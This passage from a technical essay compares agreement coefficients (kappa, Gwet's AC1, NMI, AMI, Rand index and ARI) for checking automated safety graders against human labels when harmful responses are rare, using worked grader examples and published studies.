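The formula for kappa is the same as the one for AC1, except that both plus signs become minus signs and there is a small extra term for the difference between the raters' label rates. Skewed labels therefore lower kappa and raise AC1. Xie considers the rise reasonable, arguing that high agreement between qualified raters should count as reliable.

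Gwet tested AC1 on simulated raters who behaved exactly as its model assumes. One label was correct for 95% of the items. In one setting, each rater guessed by coin flip on 5% of items. In the other, one rater guessed on 20% and the other on 5%. Kappa underestimated the true reliability by 32% to 60%, the prevalence-adjusted kappa by 4% to 12%, and AC1 by about 2% at most. AC1 also varied much less between samples, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, compared with 0.16 for kappa, when both raters guessed on 5% of 100 items.

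These results are weaker evidence than they look. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that Gwet defines the "true" reliability within the same framework that produced AC1, so AC1 can be expected to come closest to it. AC1 also varies little between samples because it depends little on the rare label, which is a drawback in safety testing, where that label matters most.

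AC1 has nevertheless spread quickly. Vach and Gerke found that citations of Gwet's paper rose from 3 in 2010 to 160 in 2021, helped by *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), in which nine raters assessed 67 patients for personality disorders. AI researchers now use it too, usually because kappa came out low. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, two annotators checked the output of an automated pipeline and judged most of it correct. Kappa was 0.000 on subsets where one annotator never used the rarer label, while AC1 stayed high.

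### Ordered scores and the legal study

AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scores by giving partial credit for near misses, such as when a judge scores a response 3 and a human gives it 4. On a four-point scale with quadratic weights, scores one point apart earn 0.89 of the credit for an exact match, those two points apart earn 0.56, and those three points apart earn nothing. Linear weights are stricter, giving 0.67 for a one-point gap and 0.33 for a two-point gap. The chance term is the estimated probability of guessing times the average credit that two random scores would earn.

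The best-known argument for AC2 in work on model judges comes from the financial data company Bloomberg. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied systems that answer legal questions from retrieved documents, using 117 real queries. To see which judge agreed best with human raters, they compared six models on how relevant the retrieved passages were, from 1 to 4:

| Judge | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | AC2, linear | AC2, quadratic |
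|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Pradhan and colleagues conclude that alpha can mislead on skewed scores and recommend AC2 together with rank correlations. Their table gives little support for this. Alpha and both versions of AC2 rank GPT-4o first, Mistral second and the smaller Prometheus model last. Alpha is also higher than linear AC2 for five of the six judges, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that skew was lowering alpha. The study's most skewed scores were for hallucinations (invented content), but the agreement table covers only search relevance.

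The paper's appendix also gets the formula wrong. It attributes AC2's stability to a denominator proportional to 1 minus the sum of the squared label shares. For two labels, that quantity is 2q(1 − q), which AC1 subtracts as its chance term. A denominator of that form would shrink toward zero as one label became dominant, the same problem the appendix criticizes in alpha. AC1 is stable because its actual denominator, 1 − 2q(1 − q), never falls below one half.

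### A grader that finds nothing

The worked example shows how these coefficients behave when the rare label matters:

| Grader and set | Raw agreement | Prevalence-adjusted kappa | AC1's chance term | AC1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rare | 0.952 | 0.904 | 0.120 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| B, rare | 0.974 | 0.948 | 0.086 | 0.972 | 0.698 |
| C, rare | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.049 | 0.947 | 0 |
| A, balanced | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.497 | 0.762 | 0.760 |
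| C, balanced | 0.500 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.200 | 0 |

On the rare set, AC1 ranks Grader C, which flags nothing, above Grader A, even though A has slightly higher raw agreement, with 48 mistakes to C's 50. C's lack of flags lowers q and therefore the chance term, and the smaller correction more than offsets the two extra mistakes. To beat C on AC1, a grader needs about 52% of its flags to be correct, compared with 50% on raw agreement.

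The same thing happens with the counts from Wan and colleagues. The toxicity classifier that found none of the 48 harmful responses has an AC1 of 0.949, and OpenAI Moderation, which found 13, has an AC1 of 0.915. Labelling every response harmless would give an AC1 of 0.952, higher than either.

This happens because Gwet's model assumes that raters guess by flipping a fair coin, which is wrong equally often on harmful and harmless items, so each rater has equal sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the human labels are perfect and a grader matches 95% of them. Under the model, the grader must have flipped a coin on 10% of the responses and got half of those wrong. It would then find about 95% of the harmful responses, whereas Grader C, with the same raw agreement, finds none of them.

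*Constructing Agreement Coefficients* defends the chance term by considering raters who put every item in one class. It argues that raters this consistent "must know what they are doing", so chance agreement should be zero. That may be true of two clinicians who examine every patient, but not of a program like C, which returns "harmless" whatever it reads. The chapter defines a random rating as one with no apparent connection to the item's characteristics, and all of C's labels fit that definition.

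AC1 also depends on prevalence. Grader A's AC1 falls from 0.945 on the rare set to 0.762 on the balanced one, although its sensitivity and specificity are the same on both. The balanced set contains more harmful responses, so its labels are more evenly divided. AC1's formula wrongly counts this as more guessing, and the chance term quadruples. Gwet acknowledges that AC1 underestimates reliability most when the classes are about equal, and that some dependence on prevalence is inevitable when sensitivity and specificity differ.

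### Expected disagreement

Vach and Gerke's main criticism is that AC1 corrects for chance using the rate at which unrelated raters would disagree, rather than the rate at which they would agree. If two raters each flag a share q of the items independently, one flags an item and the other passes it with probability 2q(1 − q), which is AC1's chance term. As one label becomes rarer, unrelated raters agree more often, but AC1 subtracts less.

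Unrelated raters can therefore get a high AC1. A grader that flagged 5% of the rare set at random would average an AC1 of 0.895, and one that flagged half of it at random would average 0.168, so AC1 has no constant baseline for random grading. In a more extreme example from Vach and Gerke, two raters both use the same label for 90% of items. They must then agree on at least 80% of items, and at that minimum, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

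They also object to describing AC1 with the verbal labels that Landis and Koch devised for kappa in 1977, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often by a lot. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding events in videos, describes AC1 this way in its quality checks. It reports 91% raw agreement and an AC1 of 0.879, and calls the agreement in its domains "substantial to near-perfect". The two overall figures imply a Scott's pi of about 0.65, near the bottom of the "substantial" band.

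Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, had made a similar objection to AC1's chance term. Feng and Zhao (2016) replied to it in *Do Not Force Agreement*. They argue that Scott's chance term would be correct only if every label were independent of every other, which is unrealistic when raters read the same items. They write AC1's chance term as 1 minus Scott's and, following Gwet, interpret it as the probability of guessing times the probability that a guess produces agreement. They also cite experimental evidence that AC1's chance term rises with task difficulty, as it should if people guess more on hard tasks, whereas alpha's falls.

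This gives AC1 a rationale, which critics said it lacked, but it doesn't justify using AC1 to check graders. The division of labels may well depend on difficulty when the task gets harder but the true mix of classes stays the same. In a safety test, the division depends mostly on how many harmful responses the set contains, which varies with the model and the prompts. Grader A's chance agreement rose fourfold for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

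### When AC1 is useful

AC1 is better suited to comparing two human raters when neither provides the reference labels. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) distinguishes reliability, the agreement between two raters, from validity, the agreement between a rater and a gold standard. A team might want to know whether a second annotator would often overturn the first one's decisions. If the annotators in *Move Fast and Mend Things* agree on nearly everything, a second opinion would seldom change a label, and a kappa of zero obscures that. AC1 also corrects for some lucky guesses, provided people guess evenly on hard items. But raw agreement measures how often a label would change more directly, and on skewed labels raw agreement and AC1 are nearly equal (0.952 and 0.945 for Grader A).

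AC1 is misleading as a measure of whether raters can recognize the rare class. Shankar and Bangdiwala compared coefficients on 14 invented tables. In two that show this problem, the raters agreed on 90 of 100 items. In the first, each rater used the rare label five times, but they never used it on the same item. In the second, each used it ten times, and they agreed on five items. Kappa is −0.05 for the first table and 0.44 for the second, while AC1 is 0.89 and 0.88, slightly higher where the raters never agreed on the rare label. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend Bangdiwala's B, partly because it resists swings like kappa's, but B has the same flaw as AC1 and also ranks Grader C above Grader A, by 0.950 to 0.947.

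Real annotation can look much the same. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) had three legal analysts judge whether citations supported the claims attached to them. All three labelled the same ten citations from each of two datasets. Citing Pradhan and colleagues among others, the paper used AC1 because kappa is unstable on unequal classes. AC1 was similar on the two datasets, at 0.88 and 0.85, but the published figures imply very different patterns of labels. On the first dataset, all three analysts gave the less common label to the same three citations, and Fleiss's kappa is about 0.85. On the second, only two of the 30 labels were the rare one, they went to different citations, and kappa was −0.07. The AC1 of 0.85 on that dataset is no evidence of whether the analysts could recognize the rare kind. Ten citations are too few to show that they couldn't, and their 84% average agreement with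 the expected labels on a larger mixed sample suggests that they could.

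## The case for clustering measures

Kappa and AC1 both require the grader and the human rater to use the same labels, so that their labels can be compared directly. Clustering programs instead sort items by similarity into groups that have numbers but no names. *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices* (Warrens and van der Hoef, 2022) gives an example with 336 proteins from the bacterium *E. coli*. The reference divides the proteins into eight classes by their location in the cell, while K-means, a standard clustering method, sorted them into four groups. There is no direct way to count how many proteins K-means got right, because its groups have no names and four groups can't match eight classes one to one.

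Statisticians have two main ways to compare groupings. One measures how much information two groupings share, and the other counts pairs of items that both groupings put together or keep apart. The first gives normalised mutual information (NMI) and, with a correction for chance, adjusted mutual information (AMI). The second gives the Rand index and, with the same kind of correction, the adjusted Rand index (ARI). All four can be applied to graders, because a grader and the human raters each split the labelled set into two groups. The argument for using the corrected versions when harms are rare is that they have a constant baseline and that a published guideline recommends AMI when groups are unequal.

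### Shared information

The entropy of a grouping measures how uncertain you are about which group an item belongs to before you look. If the groups contain shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the items, it is:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The human labels on the balanced set have an entropy of 0.693 nats, the maximum for two classes. On the rare set their entropy is only 0.199 nats, because 95% of the labels are "harmless". A grouping with a single group, such as Grader C's, has an entropy of zero.

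Mutual information is the amount by which one rater's label reduces the uncertainty about the other's:

I = H(human) + H(grader) − H(both)

Here H(both) is the entropy of the four cells of the confusion table. Mutual information is zero if the two sets of labels are unrelated, and it can't exceed the smaller of their two entropies. Grader A's labels share 0.346 nats with the human labels on the balanced set and 0.089 nats on the rare set. Most of that drop occurs because the labels in the rare set have little entropy to begin with, so the raw figures are hard to compare.

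NMI therefore divides mutual information by an upper bound, so that a perfect grader scores 1. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (Gates and Ahn, 2017) lists six bounds from the literature: the smaller entropy, the geometric mean of the two entropies, their arithmetic mean, the larger entropy, the logarithm of the larger number of groups, and the logarithm of the number of items. Switching from the smaller entropy to the larger lowers A's NMI on the rare set from 0.45 to 0.33. The figures below use the arithmetic mean, which gives A 0.378 on the rare set and 0.504 on the balanced one.

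### Counting pairs

William Rand proposed the Rand index in 1971. It is the share of all pairs of items on which two groupings agree. They agree on a pair if both put the two items in the same group or both put them in different groups.

With only two classes, the human and the grader agree on a pair of responses whenever the grader labelled both correctly or both incorrectly. On the rare set, Grader A has 952 correct labels and 48 wrong ones, which gives 452,676 pairs with two correct labels and 1,128 with two wrong ones. There are 499,500 pairs in total, so its Rand index is 0.909. A miss paired with a false alarm counts as agreement because the human and the grader both separate the two responses, even though they disagree about which one is harmful. A grader that got every label backwards would have a Rand index and an NMI of 1.

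Grader C's Rand index is 0.905, almost the same as A's. Like raw agreement, the index is high for any grader that labels most harmless responses as harmless.

### Why random groupings score well

The Rand index and NMI have another flaw, which matters more to people who compare clusterings. Both tend to rise with the number of groups, even when the groups are random. Suppose 100 responses cover five topics, with 20 responses on each, and a program sorts them at random into groups of equal size:

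| Number of random groups | Average Rand index | Average NMI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

In the last row, every response has its own group, so knowing the group identifies the response and hence its topic. The grouping therefore shares all of the topics' entropy, although the program has learned nothing about topics. With 50 groups of two, the same thing happens to a lesser degree, because a tiny group often contains a single topic by luck. The Rand index rises because most pairs of responses are on different topics, and a program that makes many small groups separates nearly every pair.

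In *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009) used simulations to show the problem. They fixed a "true" grouping of between 30 and 2,000 points, generated 10,000 random groupings for each number of groups, and averaged the scores. NMI and the Rand index rose steadily with the number of groups, while ARI stayed close to zero. On those two measures, a random solution with seven groups would therefore tend to score higher than one with three. NMI rose most steeply when there were few points per group.

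Their second simulation examined a method for deciding how many groups a dataset contains. An analyst runs a clustering program many times with each candidate number and picks the number for which the runs agree best. Vinh and colleagues replaced the program with random assignment, made 200 groupings for each number, and compared all 19,900 pairs. Average NMI again rose with the number of groups, so an analyst who measured agreement with it would tend to pick too many groups.

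ARI avoids this by applying the general correction formula to the Rand index. Lawrence Hubert and Phipps Arabie introduced it in 1985, with a null model that keeps the size of every group fixed and shuffles the items between them. This is the card shuffle behind kappa, extended to any number of groups. Let M be the total number of pairs, P the number that the first grouping puts together and Q the number that the second does. Then:

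expected Rand index = (P/M)(Q/M) + (1 − P/M)(1 − Q/M)

ARI = (Rand index − expected Rand index) / (1 − expected Rand index)

Vinh and colleagues did the same for mutual information. Take a cell of the table that compares the two groupings, with row total r and column total c. If P(n) is the probability that a shuffle puts exactly n items in that cell, the cell's expected contribution is:

sum over n of (n/N) × ln(N × n / (r × c)) × P(n)

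Adding up the cells gives the expected mutual information, E, and hence:

AMI = (I − E) / (upper bound − E)

The upper bound can again be one of several quantities, such as either mean of the entropies or the larger entropy. In the example with 100 responses, ARI and AMI average exactly zero in every row. For a grouping with one response per group, shuffling changes nothing, so the observed information minus the expected information is zero.

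Vinh and colleagues also corrected the variation of information, a distance defined as the sum of the two entropies minus twice the mutual information, and the result was identical to AMI with the arithmetic mean. In a longer study with the same main title, Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010) proved further properties of this family of measures. The correction takes computing time that grows with the number of items multiplied by the number of groups in whichever grouping has more. *Pairwise Adjusted Mutual Information* (2021) describes this as a serious drawback, but it hardly matters with two classes.

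### How little AMI changes for a grader

The worked example gives these scores:

| Grader and set | Mutual information (nats) | NMI | AMI | Rand index | ARI | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rare | 0.0893 | 0.378 | 0.377 | 0.909 | 0.568 | 0.601 |
| B, rare | 0.0891 | 0.486 | 0.485 | 0.949 | 0.678 | 0.698 |
| C, rare | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.905 | 0 | 0 |
| A, balanced | 0.3461 | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.789 | 0.577 | 0.760 |

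Correcting for chance changes the Rand index greatly but barely changes NMI. Grader A's NMI falls from 0.504 on the balanced set to 0.378 on the rare one, and its AMI falls just as much, so using AMI does not remove the effect of prevalence.

The reason is that expected mutual information is tiny when there are two classes and many responses. For weakly related labels, mutual information is about half the square of MCC. If someone shuffles a grader's labels for N responses, the square of MCC averages exactly 1/(N − 1), so the expected mutual information is about 1/(2N). With 1,000 responses that is 0.0005 nats, compared with the 0.0893 nats that Grader A shares with the human labels on the rare set. The approximation slightly understates expected mutual information when one class is rare, but not by enough to matter.

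AMI therefore removes sampling noise. In any finite sample, even unrelated labels match slightly more or less often than expected, and a departure in either direction raises mutual information. This noise shrinks as the labelled set grows, but the effect of prevalence doesn't, because it comes from the mix of classes. A flag from Grader A is much weaker evidence of harm on the rare set than on the balanced one, and subtracting 0.0005 nats doesn't change that.

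Chance agreement inflates NMI more when there are few labels. Suppose a labelled set has 20 responses, the human and the grader each call two of them harmful, and only one response is called harmful by both. NMI is 0.193. Shuffling the labels would give an average mutual information of 0.023 nats, more than a third of the 0.063 nats observed. AMI, which corrects for this, is only 0.133.

The correction for chance also matters when there are many categories. For a table with R rows and C columns, the expected mutual information is roughly (R − 1)(C − 1)/(2N), when most cells have an expected count of several items. The correction therefore matters far more for a grader that sorts harmful responses into 20 kinds of harm, such as fraud or self-harm, than for one that answers yes or no. If two raters assigned 20 equally common categories at random to 200 responses, their labels would have an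 average mutual information of 0.96 nats and an NMI of 0.32. An NMI of 0.60 on such a set would correspond to an AMI of only 0.41. Vinh and colleagues also found that the correction is most useful when groups are small, as in gene-expression data, where a group may contain only five to seven samples.

Even with 20 categories, a safety team can use kappa instead of AMI if the grader and the humans use the same category names. Kappa also corrects for random matches, and it averages zero under the same shuffle. The team needs AMI when the names don't correspond, for example when a program invents its own categories of harm and the team wants to compare them with an official list.

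### Large groups and small ones

Since AMI and ARI have the same null model, researchers have looked for other reasons to prefer one over the other. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2016) recommends ARI when the reference consists of large groups of equal size, and AMI when it is unbalanced and includes small groups. A labelled set with 5% harmful responses seems to fit the second description.

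Their reasoning uses a family of entropies named after the physicist Constantino Tsallis, which have an adjustable exponent q:

H_q = (1 − p₁^q − p₂^q − …) / (q − 1)

As q approaches 1, this becomes ordinary entropy. At q = 2, it is the probability that two items drawn at random, with replacement, come from different groups, which amounts to counting pairs. Romano and colleagues worked out the expected value for the whole family and found that correcting for it gives AMI as q approaches 1 and ARI at q = 2. The two scores therefore differ mainly in how much weight they give to groups of different sizes. A group with 1% of the items contributes 13% as much as a group with half of them in ordinary entropy, but only 4% as much at q = 2.

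Warrens and van der Hoef explain in more detail why ARI neglects small groups. For each group in one grouping, they calculate the share of its pairs that the other grouping keeps together, corrected for chance. They then average these scores, weighting each group by its number of pairs. ARI is the harmonic mean of the two averages, one for each grouping. A group twice as large as another has about four times as many pairs, and so about four times the weight.

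In the protein example, the largest class contains 43% of the proteins but has 67% of the weight in the average over the reference classes. K-means split both two-protein classes, but this had almost no effect on the ARI of 0.73. Warrens and van der Hoef also constructed two comparisons of 56 items in groups of 20, 20, 8 and 8. In the first, the groupings match perfectly on the large groups and completely mix up the small ones. The second reverses this. The ARI is 0.90 for the first and 0.36 for the second. AMI, calculated from the same tables, is 0.83 and 0.59. The first comparison still scores higher, but the gap is less than half as large, which fits the guideline. Warrens and van der Hoef note that normalised versions of mutual information are also sensitive to group size, though in a more complicated way.

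The guideline is sensible for its intended purpose of choosing between two scores for groupings with several groups. Grader A's AMI is clearly sensitive to prevalence, and the guideline doesn't imply otherwise. The choice between AMI and ARI also doesn't change the ranking in the worked example, since both place B above A and A above C.

The warning about small groups also needs adapting when there are only two classes. In the rare set, 5% of the responses are harmful, and pairs of harmful responses make up only 1,225 of the 452,000 pairs that share a human label (0.3%). Grader C, which misses every harmful response, still gets an ARI of zero. With two classes, a missed harmful response necessarily joins the harmless ones, so the mistake also lowers the score of the large group. By contrast, two small groups among several can exchange members without affecting the large ones, as in the first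 of the constructed comparisons.

Warrens and van der Hoef recommend reporting the scores of individual groups and suggest an ARI that weights all groups equally. Neither is useful when the harmful class is rare. Grader A keeps 67% of harmful pairs together, because it flags both responses in most of them and misses both in a few. But it also keeps 86% of all pairs together, since most pairs consist of two harmless responses that it passes. Its chance-corrected score for the harmful class is therefore −1.27, although it finds 80% of that class. Its equally weighted ARI would be −0.65, below the score of a grader that flags nothing. Warrens and van der Hoef acknowledge that nobody has studied these variants comprehensively and that they may have hidden limitations. Sensitivity and specificity also describe performance on each class separately, without this problem.

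### A different null model for groupings

Gates and Ahn question whether the shuffle should keep group sizes fixed. Doing so makes sense only if the clustering method would always produce groups of those sizes, and many methods wouldn't. They consider drawing at random instead, either from all groupings with a given number of groups or from all possible groupings of the items. They also argue that when one grouping is a fixed reference, only the other should vary, which they call a one-sided comparison.

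To test whether the choice of adjusted Rand index (ARI) matters, Gates and Ahn ran K-means 400 times on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, asking for ten groups each time. Almost every run produced a different set of group sizes. They compared each run with the true digits, using both the usual ARI and a one-sided version that fixed only the number of groups. The two scores were strongly correlated, but the usual ARI was consistently higher, and most runs ranked differently under the two versions.

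In another test, a different clustering method was applied to 35 studies of gene expression in cancer. In seven studies, the method scored above chance on the usual ARI but below chance on the alternative. The reverse happened in three. A few of the seven had a usual ARI above 0.4, which most readers would take as evidence that the method worked.

Gates and Ahn conclude that researchers should justify their null model by asking what the method holds fixed and whether one grouping is a reference. For a grader, the answers seem clear. It always has two labels to choose from, it can flag any number of responses, and the human labels are the reference. Researchers following these guidelines would therefore favour a one-sided comparison with all possible splits of the responses into two groups.

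Unfortunately, this amounts to flipping a fair coin for each response, because almost all ways of splitting 1,000 responses in two put about half in each group. A random split keeps any given pair together half of the time, so the expected Rand index is 0.5 whatever the prevalence. Grader A would score (0.909 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.82, on the rare set. A grader whose only flag was a false alarm would score 0.81. That grader's usual ARI is about zero, which is much more sensible.

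The guidelines correctly treat a grader's flag rate as variable, but they don't specify which rates are plausible. A uniform draw from all possible splits makes rates near 50% overwhelmingly likely, yet hardly any grader would flag about half the responses in a set where 5% are harmful. Gates and Ahn suggest that researchers could replace the uniform draw with a distribution closer to what methods produce in practice. For a grader, the obvious choice is its actual flag rate, which the shuffle already uses.

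### ARI is kappa on pairs

ARI and kappa share more than a null model. Warrens (2008), in *On the Equivalence of Cohen's Kappa and the Hubert-Arabie Adjusted Rand Index*, proves that ARI is simply kappa with pairs of items in place of single items. Imagine that each rater looks at every pair of responses and labels it "together" or "apart". For Grader A on the rare set, the results are:

| | Grader: together | Grader: apart | Total |
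|---|---|---|---|
| Human: together | 416,944 | 35,056 | 452,000 |
| Human: apart | 10,640 | 36,860 | 47,500 |
| Total | 427,584 | 71,916 | 499,500 |

The proof compares the two scores term by term. If the four counts in the table, reading across the rows, are w, x, y and z, and M is their sum, then raw agreement is (w + z)/M, which is the definition of the Rand index. The maximum is 1 in both cases, so only the expected agreement is left to check.

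For kappa, the expected number of pairs that both raters label "together" is the product of the two "together" totals divided by M, or (w + x)(w + y)/M. For ARI, the shuffle moves responses, not pairs, so it isn't obvious that the expected number is the same. But a shuffle is equally likely to send any particular pair of responses to any of the M pairs of positions. Each of the w + x pairs that the humans put together therefore has a probability of (w + y)/M of landing where the grader also puts them together. The expected number is again (w + x)(w + y)/M. Since both raters' totals are fixed, the expected number that both label "apart" must be equal too. Both scores then simplify to:

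2(wz − xy) / [(w + x)(x + z) + (w + y)(y + z)]

For Grader A this is 0.568. F1 computed on pairs also becomes ARI after correction for chance, just as ordinary F1 becomes kappa.

Warrens adds that although the formulas are the same, the inputs differ. Computing kappa requires knowing which label is which, while computing ARI doesn't. This is an advantage of ARI for clustering, but for a grader it only discards information. The 36,860 pairs that both raters separate include the 380 discordant ones, in which a miss is paired with a false alarm. Kendall's tau-b counts these 380 pairs as disagreement, but ARI counts them as agreement.

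### Why A's ARI hardly moves

ARI might still be worth using because, on this evidence, it appears to remove the effect of prevalence. Grader A has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets. Its ARI barely changes, from 0.577 on the balanced set to 0.568 on the rare one, while its kappa falls from 0.760 to 0.601.

To see whether it does, write ARI in terms of the rates at which the two raters call responses harmful. Let a be the prevalence, b the flag rate, and d the share of responses that both call harmful minus ab. Let S_a = a² + (1 − a)², which is the chance that two responses drawn at random have the same human label, and define S_b likewise for the grader. In a large sample, the share of pairs that both raters put together is the sum of the squares of the four cell shares in the confusion table. Multiplied out, this is:

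S_a S_b + 2d(2a − 1)(2b − 1) + 4d²

The first term is the share expected by chance. Subtracting it and dividing by the largest possible difference gives:

ARI = [2d(2a − 1)(2b − 1) + 4d²] / [(S_a + S_b)/2 − S_a S_b]

When half of the responses are harmful, 2a − 1 is zero and S_a is one half, so the formula reduces to 16d². Kappa is then 4d, so ARI is exactly kappa squared. On the balanced set, grader A's kappa is 0.760, and the square of that, 0.578, differs from its ARI only because the sample is finite. The square arises because the raters agree on a pair when the grader's two labels are both right or both wrong. If a share p of its labels are right, the Rand index is p² + (1 − p)². Expected agreement is one half for both pairs and single responses, so kappa is 2p − 1 and ARI is (2p − 1)².

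When the two rates are equal, the formula becomes a weighted average of kappa and kappa squared. The weight on kappa squared is 2v/(1 − 2v), where v = a(1 − a). This weight is 100% at a prevalence of one half but only about 10% at a prevalence of 5%, so ARI approaches kappa as harmful responses become rare. Intuitively, nearly every pair then contains at least one harmless response that the grader labels correctly, so agreement on the pair depends only on the other response.

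For Grader A, two changes happen to cancel. Kappa falls as harmful responses become rare, while ARI moves from the square of kappa up towards kappa. At other prevalences they don't cancel:

| Prevalence | Kappa | ARI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

These figures are all for the same grader, with 80% sensitivity and 96% specificity. Its ARI rises with prevalence to a peak of 0.69 at 20%, then falls. The two invented sets lie on either side of that peak and happen to give similar ARIs. At 1% prevalence, a realistic rate for a well-behaved model, the grader's ARI is less than half its value on either set.

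## What normalised mutual information gets wrong, and what carries over to graders

AMI corrects mutual information for chance, which barely changes a grader's score. NMI has other problems too, according to *Mutual information and the encoding of contingency tables* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2024). Ordinary mutual information leaves out the information needed to describe the contingency table, which is the general name for a confusion table with any number of groups. Researchers usually divide mutual information by an average of two entropies, one of which belongs to the output they are judging. Jerdee and colleagues study networks, where programs may find many groups. For a grader with two labels, the amount left out is tiny, but the divisor can change which grader scores higher.

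### The cost of describing the table

Mutual information measures how much shorter a message can be when the receiver already has something related to it. Suppose a colleague has Grader A's labels for the rare set, and you want to send the human labels as briefly as possible. Picking out one of K equally likely possibilities takes ln K nats. Newman, Cantwell and Young (2019), in *Improved mutual information measure for classification and community detection*, divide the message into three parts:

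1. The number of harmful responses, which is 50. Your colleague would need this even without the grader's labels, so it cancels out of the comparison.
2. The confusion table. Your colleague already knows that the grader flagged 78 responses and the humans 50, so the table depends only on how many responses both flagged. That could be any number from 0 to 50, which makes 51 possible tables. Sending the right one takes ln 51, or 3.9 nats.
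3. The labels themselves. You specify which 40 of the 78 flagged responses are harmful, and which 10 of the other 922. This takes about 105 nats.

Without the grader's labels, you would have to pick out 50 harmful responses from 1,000, which takes about 196 nats. The grader therefore saves you 91 nats, or 87 if you count the table. The usual formula gives 0.0893 nats per response, or 89 in total, which approximates the saving without the table. Newman and colleagues subtract the table's cost and call the result reduced mutual information:

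reduced mutual information = mutual information − ln(number of possible tables) / N

The omission matters most when a program makes many groups. If it puts each response in its own group, the table has one column per response, showing whether that response is harmful. Sending the table then takes as much information as sending the labels directly, so the grouping saves nothing. Ordinary mutual information still takes its highest possible value, because it doesn't count the information needed to send the table.

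Mutual information can also mislead in less extreme cases. Newman and colleagues compared two ways of dividing a network of friendships in a university karate club, whose members are widely agreed to form two communities. One method found two groups and the other found four, and each misplaced one student. Mutual information was slightly higher for the four groups, at 0.807 bits per student compared with 0.788 for the two. But there were 428 possible tables for the four-group division and only 16 for the two-group one. Subtracting the bits per student needed to specify the table reversed the order, giving 0.550 for the four groups and 0.670 for the two. The order also reversed for 178 Italian wines made from three kinds of grape. Mutual information was higher for a division into six groups than for a division into three that misplaced only five wines, while reduced mutual information was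 higher for the three groups.

Newman and colleagues show that AMI's correction equals the average amount of information needed to send the table if every shuffle of the labels is equally likely. They object that shuffles almost never produce a table like that of a working classifier. The chance that a shuffle would put 40 of Grader A's 78 flags on harmful responses is less than 1 in 10³⁹. Reduced mutual information instead treats all 51 possible tables as equally likely.

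That assumption overestimates the information needed to describe the table when two groupings are similar, because their tables then have a few large entries and many small ones. Jerdee and colleagues therefore use an encoding that adapts to how uneven the table is. In one of their examples, a program splits each of three true groups into three subgroups of three items. Relative to a perfect match on the same measure, the program scores 1 if the measure ignores the information needed to describe the table, less than 0.5 if it treats all tables as equally likely, and 0.75 with the new encoding. In tests on 100,000 artificial networks, the new encoding changed the mutual information when the groupings were similar, sometimes by 20% or more.

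These refinements make little difference to a grader's score. Encoding the table takes 3.9 of the 91 nats that Grader A saves on the rare set, and 3.7 of the 90 that B saves. With the adaptive encoding, the figure for A is also about 4 nats. The number of nats per item is roughly proportional to the number of cells in the table and shrinks as the labelled set grows, so with two labels it matters only when the set is very small. In the earlier set of 20 responses, where the human and the grader each flag two and agree on one, specifying which of the three possible tables occurred takes 1.1 nats, two-thirds of the saving. The reduced score, as a share of a perfect grader's score, is 0.136, almost the same as the AMI of 0.133.

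### A divisor that depends on the grader

The choice of divisor affects NMI at any sample size. On the rare set, Graders A and B share almost the same amount of information with the human labels (0.0893 and 0.0891 nats), yet NMI is 0.378 for A and 0.486 for B. The gap comes from the divisor, which is the mean of the human labels' entropy (0.199 nats) and the entropy of the grader's own labels. A's divisor is larger because it flags 78 responses, which gives its labels an entropy of 0.274 nats, while B flags only 40, which gives 0.168 nats.

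Jerdee and colleagues divide by the score that the true labels would get against themselves. For ordinary mutual information, this is the entropy of the human labels, which is the same for every grader and so cannot affect the ranking:

| Score on the rare set | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (nats per response) | 0.0893 | 0.0891 |
| NMI, divided by the mean entropy | 0.378 | 0.486 |
| Divided by the human labels' entropy | 0.450 | 0.449 |
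| Reduced, divided by a perfect grader's score | 0.454 | 0.452 |

Other symmetric divisors do not solve the problem. B still scores higher, with 0.53 against 0.45 when the divisor is the smaller of the two entropies, and 0.45 against 0.33 when it is the larger.

The usual NMI can even give a higher score to a less informative grader. Suppose another grader finds 25 of the 50 harmful responses and raises four false alarms. It shares 0.071 nats of information with the human labels, about a fifth less than A, but its NMI is 0.429, well above A's. Kappa also puts this grader slightly ahead of A, by 0.62 to 0.60, because it makes 29 mistakes and A makes 48. That reason doesn't justify the NMI ranking, because NMI is supposed to measure shared information, not mistakes.

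A and B tie on information, meaning that their verdicts remove about the same amount of uncertainty for someone who knows how reliable each verdict is. One may still be better than the other, depending on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm.

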